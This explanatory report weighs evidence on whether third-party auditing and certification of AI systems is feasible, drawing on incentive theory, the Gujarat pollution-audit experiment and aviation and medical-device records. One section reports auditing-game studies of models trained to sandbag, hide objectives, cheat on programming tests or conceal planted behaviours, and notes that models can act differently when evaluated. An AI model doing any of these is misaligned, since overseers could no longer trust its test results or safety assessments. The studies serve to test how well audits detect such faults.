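# Third-party auditing and certification of AI systems: evidence on feasibility

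## What an AI audit and an AI certificate are, and what makes them feasible

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets criteria set in advance. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the developer and its customers. An AI certificate is a formal statement by such an auditor that the system or organisation meets a standard, and it is usually valid for a limited period. Outside bodies have long checked company accounts, aircraft and medical devices in this way, but the practice is new for AI. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether outside bodies can already do this work properly, or whether such schemes should wait until methods, standards and auditors mature.

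A hypothetical but ordinary case helps distinguish the terms. A firm sells software that scores CVs against the job description and gives the employer a ranked list. Employers have started to ask whether the software treats women and older applicants fairly, and the firm would like to answer with a certificate.

### Who checks, and what the words mean

The usual vocabulary comes from outside AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, sorts checks by who performs them. The firm's own engineers, or a consultant working under the firm's control, perform a first-party check when they test the tool. An employer who tests the tool before buying it performs a second-party check, because it has an interest as a user. A third-party check requires someone independent of the firm who has no such interest.

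The ISO/IEC definition does not mention payment, and writers on AI disagree about whether a third party can be paid by the organisation it audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve "third party" for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators or journalists, and call a hired outsider "external". Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, accept a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They work at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so the looser definition is in their interest, but it also matches normal practice in financial auditing. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a paid auditor can be a third party, and whether the fee biases the auditor's judgement is an empirical question.

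An evaluation is a test of what the tool does. Suppose testers feed it 1,000 CVs from men and 200 from women, and it shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 46 of the women (23%). Those figures are the result of an evaluation. An audit compares them with a criterion to determine whether the tool passes. If the standard is that the women's rate must be at least 80% of the men's, the tool fails, because the women's rate is only 77% of the men's. It would have passed if it had shortlisted two more women.

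Whether a shortfall of two women is enough to fail the tool depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which requires the auditor to choose a starting presumption, much as a court does. In a sample of 200, chance alone would typically move the number of shortlisted women by about six either way. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies, and wants strong evidence before failing it, would therefore not fail it over a shortfall of two. An auditor who presumes that it does not comply would refuse the certificate even if the tool had shortlisted 50 women. Unless the standard specifies which presumption applies, two competent auditors can disagree about identical data.

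Certification is a third party's statement, issued after an audit, that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC add that such a statement provides no legal guarantee by itself. Accreditation is official recognition that the auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. People in the business confuse the two. Workday (2025), a large vendor of hiring and personnel software, announced "two highly respected third party accreditations" for its AI governance programme. It had actually obtained a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an attestation that its practices align with a US government risk framework. In the ISO/IEC sense, only the two assessors that examined Workday could hold an accreditation.

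### A model, a deployed system or an organisation

The CV firm also has to decide what the certificate will cover. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of audit and want all three done, with the findings of each feeding into the others. A model audit examines the language model before its release. An application audit examines a product built on the model. A governance audit examines the organisation that designs and distributes the model.

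Each option has a drawback for the CV firm. If it rents its language model from a larger developer, it probably cannot give an auditor access to that model. Employers care about the deployed tool, but its behaviour depends on how each employer sets it up. The firm's own procedures are the easiest to certify, but they are the least relevant to what employers want to know.

Workday holds a management-system certificate, which covers how the company runs its processes and does not rate any product's results. Greenhouse, another hiring-software vendor, describes its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as validating its "governance framework". Meanwhile, job applicants are suing Workday over what its tools allegedly do. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. The case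 is still open. Workday asked the court in November to stop applicants from suing as a group, and argued that it made none of the decisions they challenge, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an account on a small site that links to the court filings. The certificate cannot settle the dispute for either side, because how well a company runs its processes does not establish whether its tools are biased.

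In its defence, Workday told the court that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. An auditor who tested one configuration thoroughly would still know rather little about the others.

Researchers also confuse these objects. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about AI audits that examine the surrounding system as well as the model. Many of the documents nonetheless equated a model's accuracy with the whole system's performance. Davis and colleagues point out that auditors in aerospace must test the whole system for system-level faults.

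### The chain behind a certificate

In ISO/IEC terminology, a "scheme" is the set of rules that specifies what is checked, against which requirements and by what method. A working scheme has several linked parts, starting with a standard.

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but they committed to having minimum internal standards for their safety controls only by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Until the standards exist, an auditor can do useful preparation, such as reading documents and meeting staff, but cannot conclude that a company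 meets them.

A standard must then be turned into testable criteria, which Lam and colleagues define as verifiable conditions that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the evidence available. For example, "The tool shall avoid unfair bias" is too vague to qualify, but an auditor can test whether "The women's shortlisting rate is at least 80% of the men's, on the last twelve months of applications." This more precise criterion covers only sex, however, and leaves out age, disability and everything else an employer might have meant by fairness.

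An auditor can run CVs through the tool, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or leave the testing to the firm and examine its procedures and records, which they call indirect verification. They base their own framework on indirect verification because it is cheaper at scale and because auditors who run the tests may be poor judges of their own testing. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. That seems to matter for a CV tool, because in indirect verification the auditor sees only what the firm has chosen to record.

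[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "With a CV tool the concession matters, because under indirect verification the auditor sees only what the firm has chosen to record."]

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning that the auditor can send the system any queries it chooses and see the answers. They accept that this won't reveal some things, such as whether the developers followed good practice. White-box access also covers the model's weights, internal workings and training data, but companies are more reluctant to grant it.

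Accreditors oversee auditors. UKAS, the British national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. For audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Lam and colleagues cite an old worry about such arrangements, the "regress of mistrust", in which each layer of checking moves the doubt up to the next. In practice the regress stops at a body whose authority people accept, whether that authority comes from government, contracts or the market.

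The result then has to reach the people who rely on it. Lam and colleagues report that most AI auditors publish neither their findings nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. An employer who sees only a logo on the CV firm's website cannot tell which version of the tool the auditor examined or which criteria the auditor used.

Finally, someone has to keep checking after certification, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. The body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. If the CV firm's supplier replaces the language model in March, a certificate from February no longer describes the product. A scheme therefore needs a re-certification trigger, a rule that specifies which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

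### Where the disagreement lies

How much practical experience of AI auditing exists is disputed. There is a good deal of activity, but outsiders can inspect little of it. About two thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed propose an audit method without applying an existing one. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and only 3.4% describe audits that produce a standard or certificate. The review may understate practical experience, because its searches ended in November 2024, covered one kind of audit and could not capture confidential commercial work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the wider trade in checking AI systems, but reports that the quality of their services is unclear.

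Sources also disagree about what other technical sectors show. Brundage and colleagues stress that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms, and that oversight in many industries began only after major disasters. The UK government draws a less encouraging lesson from the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost kept many firms out. Both points can be true, because a mature sector is good evidence that outside checking can work but much weaker evidence about how it works in its first years.

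The third dispute is whether fast change is a reason to wait. The UK government thinks that certifying AI auditors' methods now could imply a consensus that does not exist, and would make those methods harder to update. It judges the market too immature for the full benefits of process certification or accreditation, and its roadmap did not cover certifying AI products. It has chosen to build up the profession first. A consortium has since taken on that work, with the computing institute BCS leading on professionalisation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Brundage and colleagues see the same speed as a reason to start at once and to monitor continuously. But they too would start with modest levels of assurance, and they consider the two highest of their four levels infeasible for now.

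### Five conditions for feasibility

The existence of certificates is weak evidence that certification is feasible, because anyone can issue one. A certification scheme is feasible when five conditions all hold for the particular object it certifies.

An audit needs agreed criteria, specific enough that two competent auditors with the same evidence would usually reach the same conclusion. It also needs valid tests, whose results predict how the system behaves in real use. An audit can meet one requirement without the other. For example, everyone might agree on the 80% rule for the CV tool even though the test CVs look nothing like the applications that employers receive.

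The scheme needs enough competent auditors to meet demand without lowering its standards. Auditing the CV tool requires people who understand statistics, machine learning and employment law, or teams that cover all three. According to the UK government, British assurance providers already report difficulty finding staff with the full range of skills.

Access and independence form a single condition because they can conflict. The auditor needs data and systems that only the firm can open, and a firm that chooses its auditor, pays the fee and controls the access can make a critical auditor's work difficult in several ways. The UK government's list of four market barriers (quality, skills, information access and innovation) has no separate entry for independence, which seems a real omission.

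Lastly, an audit's conclusions must stay true long enough for someone to use them. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If an audit of the CV tool takes three months and the firm changes the scoring every month, the certificate is already out of date when it is issued. A certificate for the firm's management procedures would last longer, because procedures change more slowly, but employers would learn less from it about how the tool ranks applicants. Showing that it is feasible to audit one object, such as the procedures, therefore does not show that it is feasible to audit another, such as the tool.

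Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions:

| Condition | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreed criteria | Audits that laws already require; progress on official standards |
| Valid tests | Outside assessments of AI developers; comparisons of test results with behaviour in use |
| Enough competent auditors | Surveys of auditors; pilot schemes; numbers of accredited bodies |
| Access with independence | Incentive theory; controlled experiments; the record of accounting and medical devices |
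| Conclusions that last | Certification of changing software in other sectors; the pace of change in AI products |

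## Incentive theory and controlled experiments on auditors

A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can press the auditor for a favourable result. Economists have modelled when an auditor will give in, and one team has tested a remedy in a large field experiment on polluting factories. Even an honest auditor can miss a fault, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens with language models by planting faults and asking other people or programs to find them.

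### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

The standard account of why buyers want certificates comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars. A car's owner knows whether it is any good but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. As an illustration, suppose that cars are worth between nothing and £20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth half as much again to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of £10,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of £5,000 to their owners and £7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay £10,000. If the price falls to £7,500, more of the better cars are withdrawn, and buyers will pay only £5,625. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less than that price to buyers, so the market disappears.

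The market for CV-screening software has a milder form of the same problem. An employer comparing two tools cannot see which firm tested for bias and which only claimed to, so the firm that did the testing has trouble charging for it. A certificate could solve this, and Akerlof lists certification alongside guarantees, brand names and professional licences as institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality. Akerlof also remarks, in a passage about schools, that a certifying body has to be credible. If employers don't believe the certifier, the firm that tested will still have trouble charging for it.

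Even a credible certifier may have little reason to tell buyers much. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets some minimum, and can still capture a large share of the gains.

For example, suppose the values buyers place on products are spread evenly from £0 to £100, and the products cost nothing to make. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, the seller of a £10 product will pay at most £10 for the service. The most profitable single fee is £50, which half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns £25 per product on the market. Now suppose it passes practically everything. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless and value a certified one at the average, £50. Every seller will pay up to £50 to avoid that assumption, so the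 certifier earns about £50 per product, twice as much as before, while telling buyers almost nothing.

This result takes quality as fixed. If producers can decide how much to invest in quality, a certificate that everyone receives gives them no reason to invest, and according to *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) the certifier then has to reveal some information. The paper also points out that no one has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificate carries no information. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, a follow-up to Lizzeri's model, finds that a certifier strengthens sellers' incentive to supply quality, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

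AI developers choose how much to spend on testing, so the most pessimistic version of Lizzeri's result probably does not apply to them. The result is still a reason to be wary of a certificate that reports only a pass. The secrecy that Lam and colleagues found among AI auditors is roughly what the model predicts, though confidentiality agreements explain it just as well.

### When leniency pays

Unlike Lizzeri's certifier, credit rating agencies do not commit to a disclosure rule in advance. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that sets its fee, studies the investment and shows the seller a proposed rating. The seller pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from a bad rating. The agency is restrained only by its reputation, because investors ignore its later ratings if a highly rated investment defaults and they can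 tell that the agency knew better. It inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from being ignored.

Whether competition disciplines the agencies depends on a model's assumptions. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Bolton and colleagues found that for a broad range of assumptions two agencies serve the market worse than one, because a seller who dislikes one rating can ask for another and publish only the better of the two. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers can bind themselves to a rule, whereas Bolton and colleagues assume that they cannot, and that some investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor.

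The pessimistic model seems to fit voluntary AI audits better. A developer can approach several auditors that use different methods, many customers will look only at the certification logo, and the developer usually has no obligation to publish an unfavorable opinion.

The same reasoning applies to any auditor whom the client can replace. A lenient report pays when

V > p × L

where V is the profit that the auditor would lose if an honest report drove the client away, p is the probability that somebody exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor would lose on exposure.

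Suppose the CV firm's auditor earns £15,000 a year from the firm and expects to keep it as a client for four more years, so V is £60,000. If exposed, the auditor would lose its accreditation and its other clients, worth £800,000 in all. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is £40,000, so the auditor gains £20,000 on average by being lenient. That gain falls to zero when the chance of exposure reaches 7.5%. If random re-testing raised the chance to 10%, the expected loss would be £80,000, and the auditor would be better off being honest.

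A rule that stopped the client from dismissing its auditor would instead reduce V to zero. The auditor would then have no reason to lie, but also no particular reason to work hard. Bolton and colleagues see the same problem in a reform that New York's attorney general agreed with the rating agencies, under which sellers pay upfront regardless of the rating. In their model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings, but it does not stop sellers from shopping for them unless the agencies must also disclose every rating a seller requests. Because the reform may also weaken the incentive to be accurate, they suggest overseeing the agencies' methods too.

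The figures for the CV auditor are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If only half of all clients would leave after a bad report, V falls to £30,000 and honesty becomes more profitable than dishonesty at the original odds. The hardest number to guess is p. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always recognise a dishonest rating once an investment defaults, which they call "somewhat extreme". The assumption would be even more extreme for hiring software, because defaults are public, while an applicant whom a biased tool ranks low will usually never find out.

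Auditors of the leading AI developers have only a few possible clients, so each client accounts for much of an auditor's income, which raises V. But exposure would also do such an auditor more harm, because everyone in a small market would hear of it. Exposure can even put an auditor out of business, as it did Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

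Stahl and Strausz (2017) give a reason to hesitate before making buyers, rather than sellers, pay for certification. When sellers pay, a buyer learns something even from a missing certificate, because a seller with a good product would have obtained one. When buyers pay, a missing certificate shows only that nobody has ordered a check. Stahl and Strausz add that a certifier who sells to buyers gains from keeping the market opaque. However, their argument concerns what buyers can infer from honest certificates, not how to make a paid auditor more truthful.

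### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more truthful audits comes from India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state where factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

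The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Prices suggest these safeguards did not work well. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, yet plants reported paying 24,000 on average for the whole audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

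The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
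- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old rules. About 29% of auditors' readings at these plants falsely reported a pollutant as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, while the back-checks found 59% of them over the limit. Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, although only 19% belonged there.

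Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. This is some evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and co-authors, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It doesn't refute that view, because random assignment also removed much of the involvement.

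Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. The estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped readings at the 99th percentile, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, since an accurate report was likely to have expensive consequences only for plants far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or ordered utilities cut off in more than 70% of its actions against plants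 at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants just above it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer some hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose readings at an old-rules plant had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

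The researchers think the parts of the reform depend on each other, and the inequality helps show why. Higher pay without back-checks leaves p near zero, so an auditor can take the money without doing the work. Back-checks without assignment do not change V, so a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the fee is too low, an assigned auditor cannot afford to do the work. The Gujarat results are not evidence that the cheapest part would work alone.

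How much of this carries over to AI depends on what the auditor measures. An audit of the CV tool's shortlisting rates can be repeated, like a pollution reading. If the firm has kept the same version of the tool and gives a second tester access, that tester could run the same applications through it a week later and should get nearly the same number. An opinion on whether a company's safety culture is adequate cannot be checked this way, because two auditors might honestly disagree and a back-check would not show which was wrong.

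Gujarat also had a court order that made audits compulsory and a regulator with real powers, yet about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year. A voluntary AI certificate has no authority behind it that could assign an auditor, and a firm that disliked its assigned auditor could go without the certificate. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would with a large AI developer. They also warn that their results cover only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

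Proposals for auditing AI borrow some of this logic but don't yet have evidence of their own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that prevent auditor shopping, with cooling-off periods for people who move between audit firms and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that payment is the right focus, and that honest audits will cost more, since the central fund paid nearly twice the going rate.

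### Whether an honest auditor would find the fault

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, but it was difficult to get them to do it and report the result. An auditor of a language model may be willing to look for faults and still not know how. Researchers study this problem with blind tests, often called auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a fault and another group has to find it without knowing what it is.

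*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a model was trained to seek high scores from its grading system and to conceal this. Three of four teams detected the hidden objective. The result was encouraging, but the experiment covered only one fault in one model, and the teams knew they were looking for something.

At the end of the year, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project led from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They examined whether auditors could spot "sandbagging", which means that a model scores below its true ability on a test. Sandbagging matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed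 on purpose. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. A second team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours, during which they could question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not retrain them. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that random guessing would get on average.

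The false positives matter as much as the miss. A certifier that refuses certificates to sound products will soon lose its clients or face pressure to lower its threshold. Taylor and colleagues found that brief training on correct answers restored full performance in every underperforming model, so an auditor who could do this might remove the problem without identifying it. The same training sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so it was an unreliable detector.

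The experiment tested a single audit team against opponents who were trying to defeat it. Simple methods mostly worked in a practice round where the opponents made only a token effort. The paper acknowledges that ten models and one team are too few for any statistical estimate.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got around the small numbers by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in four ways, varying how the model learned it and how thoroughly they trained the model not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

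| Tools available to the agent | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model write the user's side, with a helper model writing many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
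| Chat, plus a control that steers the model's internal state towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The scoring was lenient, since the agent could submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and needed only one to be correct. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

The averages combine very different results for different models. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples and then had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A developer that tested its audit methods only on the easy models would greatly overestimate how well they work.

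These experiments give mixed evidence on whether inspecting a model's internals reveals more than questioning it, as auditors often assume when they ask for white-box access. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, white-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models but were on average slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly not to confess. Black-box tools did best overall. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, by contrast, reading the models' answers misled the auditors. Measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models, though they also raised false alarms.

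The difference may come from the type of fault. Many of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in conversation if the auditor asks the right question, but when a model successfully imitates a weaker one, its answers reveal much less.

"Black-box" access also covers a wide range. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* worked without the model's weights but required controls that an ordinary chat window lacks, and an auditor with only a customer's account would be closer to the 35.5%. In the sandbagging exercise, the most useful permission was to retrain the model, which many developers would not readily grant. The case for deep access seems to rest more on letting the auditor try another method when the first fails than on any particular tool for reading a model's internals.

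The agent also did not always use its tools well. It never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper model. In another case, a white-box tool identified features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may shrink as agents improve. Models much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 are already available, so an agent built today would probably score higher on the same 56 models.

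It is much less clear what the scores imply about real faults. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves traces in a small part of the model, whereas a fault that emerges over the whole course of training could be more diffuse. Planted behaviours may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and note that a model that reasoned its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning. Nobody has a set of models with known natural faults, so this can't yet be checked. Frontier models can also behave differently during evaluation, which weakens any conclusion that rests on test behaviour alone.

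Even if the success rates did carry over, a clean report would be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 5% of models have a serious hidden fault, and auditors find 58% of such faults and never report one that isn't there. After a clean report, the chance of a fault falls from 5% to about 2.2%. At the 22% success rate of the hardest group, it falls only to 3.9%. A certificate based on such an audit should state roughly that competent people looked and found nothing, and buyers should not infer much more.

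Weak detection also undermines the remedy that worked in Gujarat. A back-check exposes a dishonest auditor only if an honest one would have got a different result. If honest auditors miss 42% of hidden faults, an auditor who never reports them is only about 2.4 times as likely as an honest one to leave out a fault that a second auditor then finds. Punishing auditors for one such miss would often punish honest ones. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence, because an honest auditor would have only about a 1% chance of missing all five. An auditor of hiring tools might have enough clients for such a pattern to emerge, but an auditor of frontier developers, with only a handful, might work for years before anyone could tell whether it was honest.

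## The record in aviation, medical devices and accounting

The Gujarat experiment was too short to show how well outside checking works over decades, once companies have learned its weak points and governments no longer want to pay for it. Aviation, medical devices and company accounting have longer records. The law requires outside checks in all three sectors, and checkers in each have approved something they should have stopped.

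### Aviation

A US airline cannot carry passengers on a new model of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design. The FAA writes the safety rules, the manufacturer runs the tests and calculations, and the FAA decides whether the results show that the design complies. This takes years, even for a revision of an old design. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, the latest version of a 1960s aircraft, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017.

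Aircraft manufacturers make many certification decisions themselves. US law lets the FAA authorise a company's employees to find, on the agency's behalf, that a part or system meets the rules. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these engineers at Boeing, and they answered to FAA specialists. After that Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. In the MAX years, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw around 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement. In ISO/IEC terms this is a first-party check under government supervision. The FAA delegates for practical reasons. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

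Two 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that attribute the crashes to control software that Boeing updated and deployed without adequate review, and to pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors. The software, MCAS, could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, which was false on both flights.

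Investigators disagreed about how far delegation was at fault. The US House transport committee blamed it heavily in its final report of September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing went on assuming that pilots would react within four seconds, and the employees with delegated authority who knew of the test did not tell the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it, partly because Boeing had described the system in fragments to different groups. But in January 2020 a committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation called the certification system effective and delegation an essential part of it.

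The defenders of delegation have a point. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they could have done so even if the FAA had delegated nothing. Still, under delegation the people best placed to warn the regulator depended on Boeing for their careers. An outside auditor who annoys a client loses one client, so by the previous section's reasoning about leniency, these employees had more to lose from candour than most auditors do.

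In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for certification work, and managers may not interfere with these employees. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees. The FAA had taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and it returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025.

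Commercial aviation's safety record is excellent, even with the MAX crashes included. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a co-author calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death on commercial flights worldwide was one in 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968–1977. Certification doesn't explain all of the decline in risk, since engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over those years. But the figures are evidence that outside checking can work while relying heavily on the manufacturer.

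### Medical devices

The European Union relies largely on private organisations to check medical devices. Before a company can sell a higher-risk product such as a pacemaker, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. EU law sets the requirements, and European standards supply much of the detail. The system follows the auditee-pays model, in which the manufacturer chooses one of dozens of notified bodies and pays it. National authorities supervise the notified bodies.

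The best-known failure of European medical device certification is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants. A British government review found them roughly twice as likely to rupture as other brands. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and reviewed its design file. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's purchase records or had an implant tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

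A chemical test would have exposed this fault, so the auditors did not face the scientific difficulty that auditors of language models face. TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. The rules also required little of it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence of a problem. An auditor who checks only a company's documented procedures will usually not find that evidence.

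The EU replaced the old rules in 2017 with the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires more clinical evidence and obliges notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Existing notified bodies also had to qualify again, which caused delays. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' own association, Team-NB, reports that only 18 had been designated in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 36 in 2022. Designating one took 842 days on average, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), in which the Commission asked for more time.

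According to the Commission's figures, notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates under the new rules by October 2022 and expected to reach about 7,000 by May 2024 if nothing changed. But 21,376 certificates under the old rules would expire between January 2023 and May 2024, most of them in the last five months. A manufacturer whose certificate lapsed without a replacement would have to stop placing the device on the market, and the Commission feared shortages that would put patients at risk.

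The running totals come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys every notified body for the Commission:

| End of | Applications under the 2017 regulation | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

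The notified bodies did slightly better than they had forecast, but a month after the original deadline they had issued fewer than half as many certificates as were due to expire. The difference between the columns does not exactly measure the backlog, because 9,724 of the applications up to February 2026 concerned changes to existing certificates, and one application can produce several certificates.

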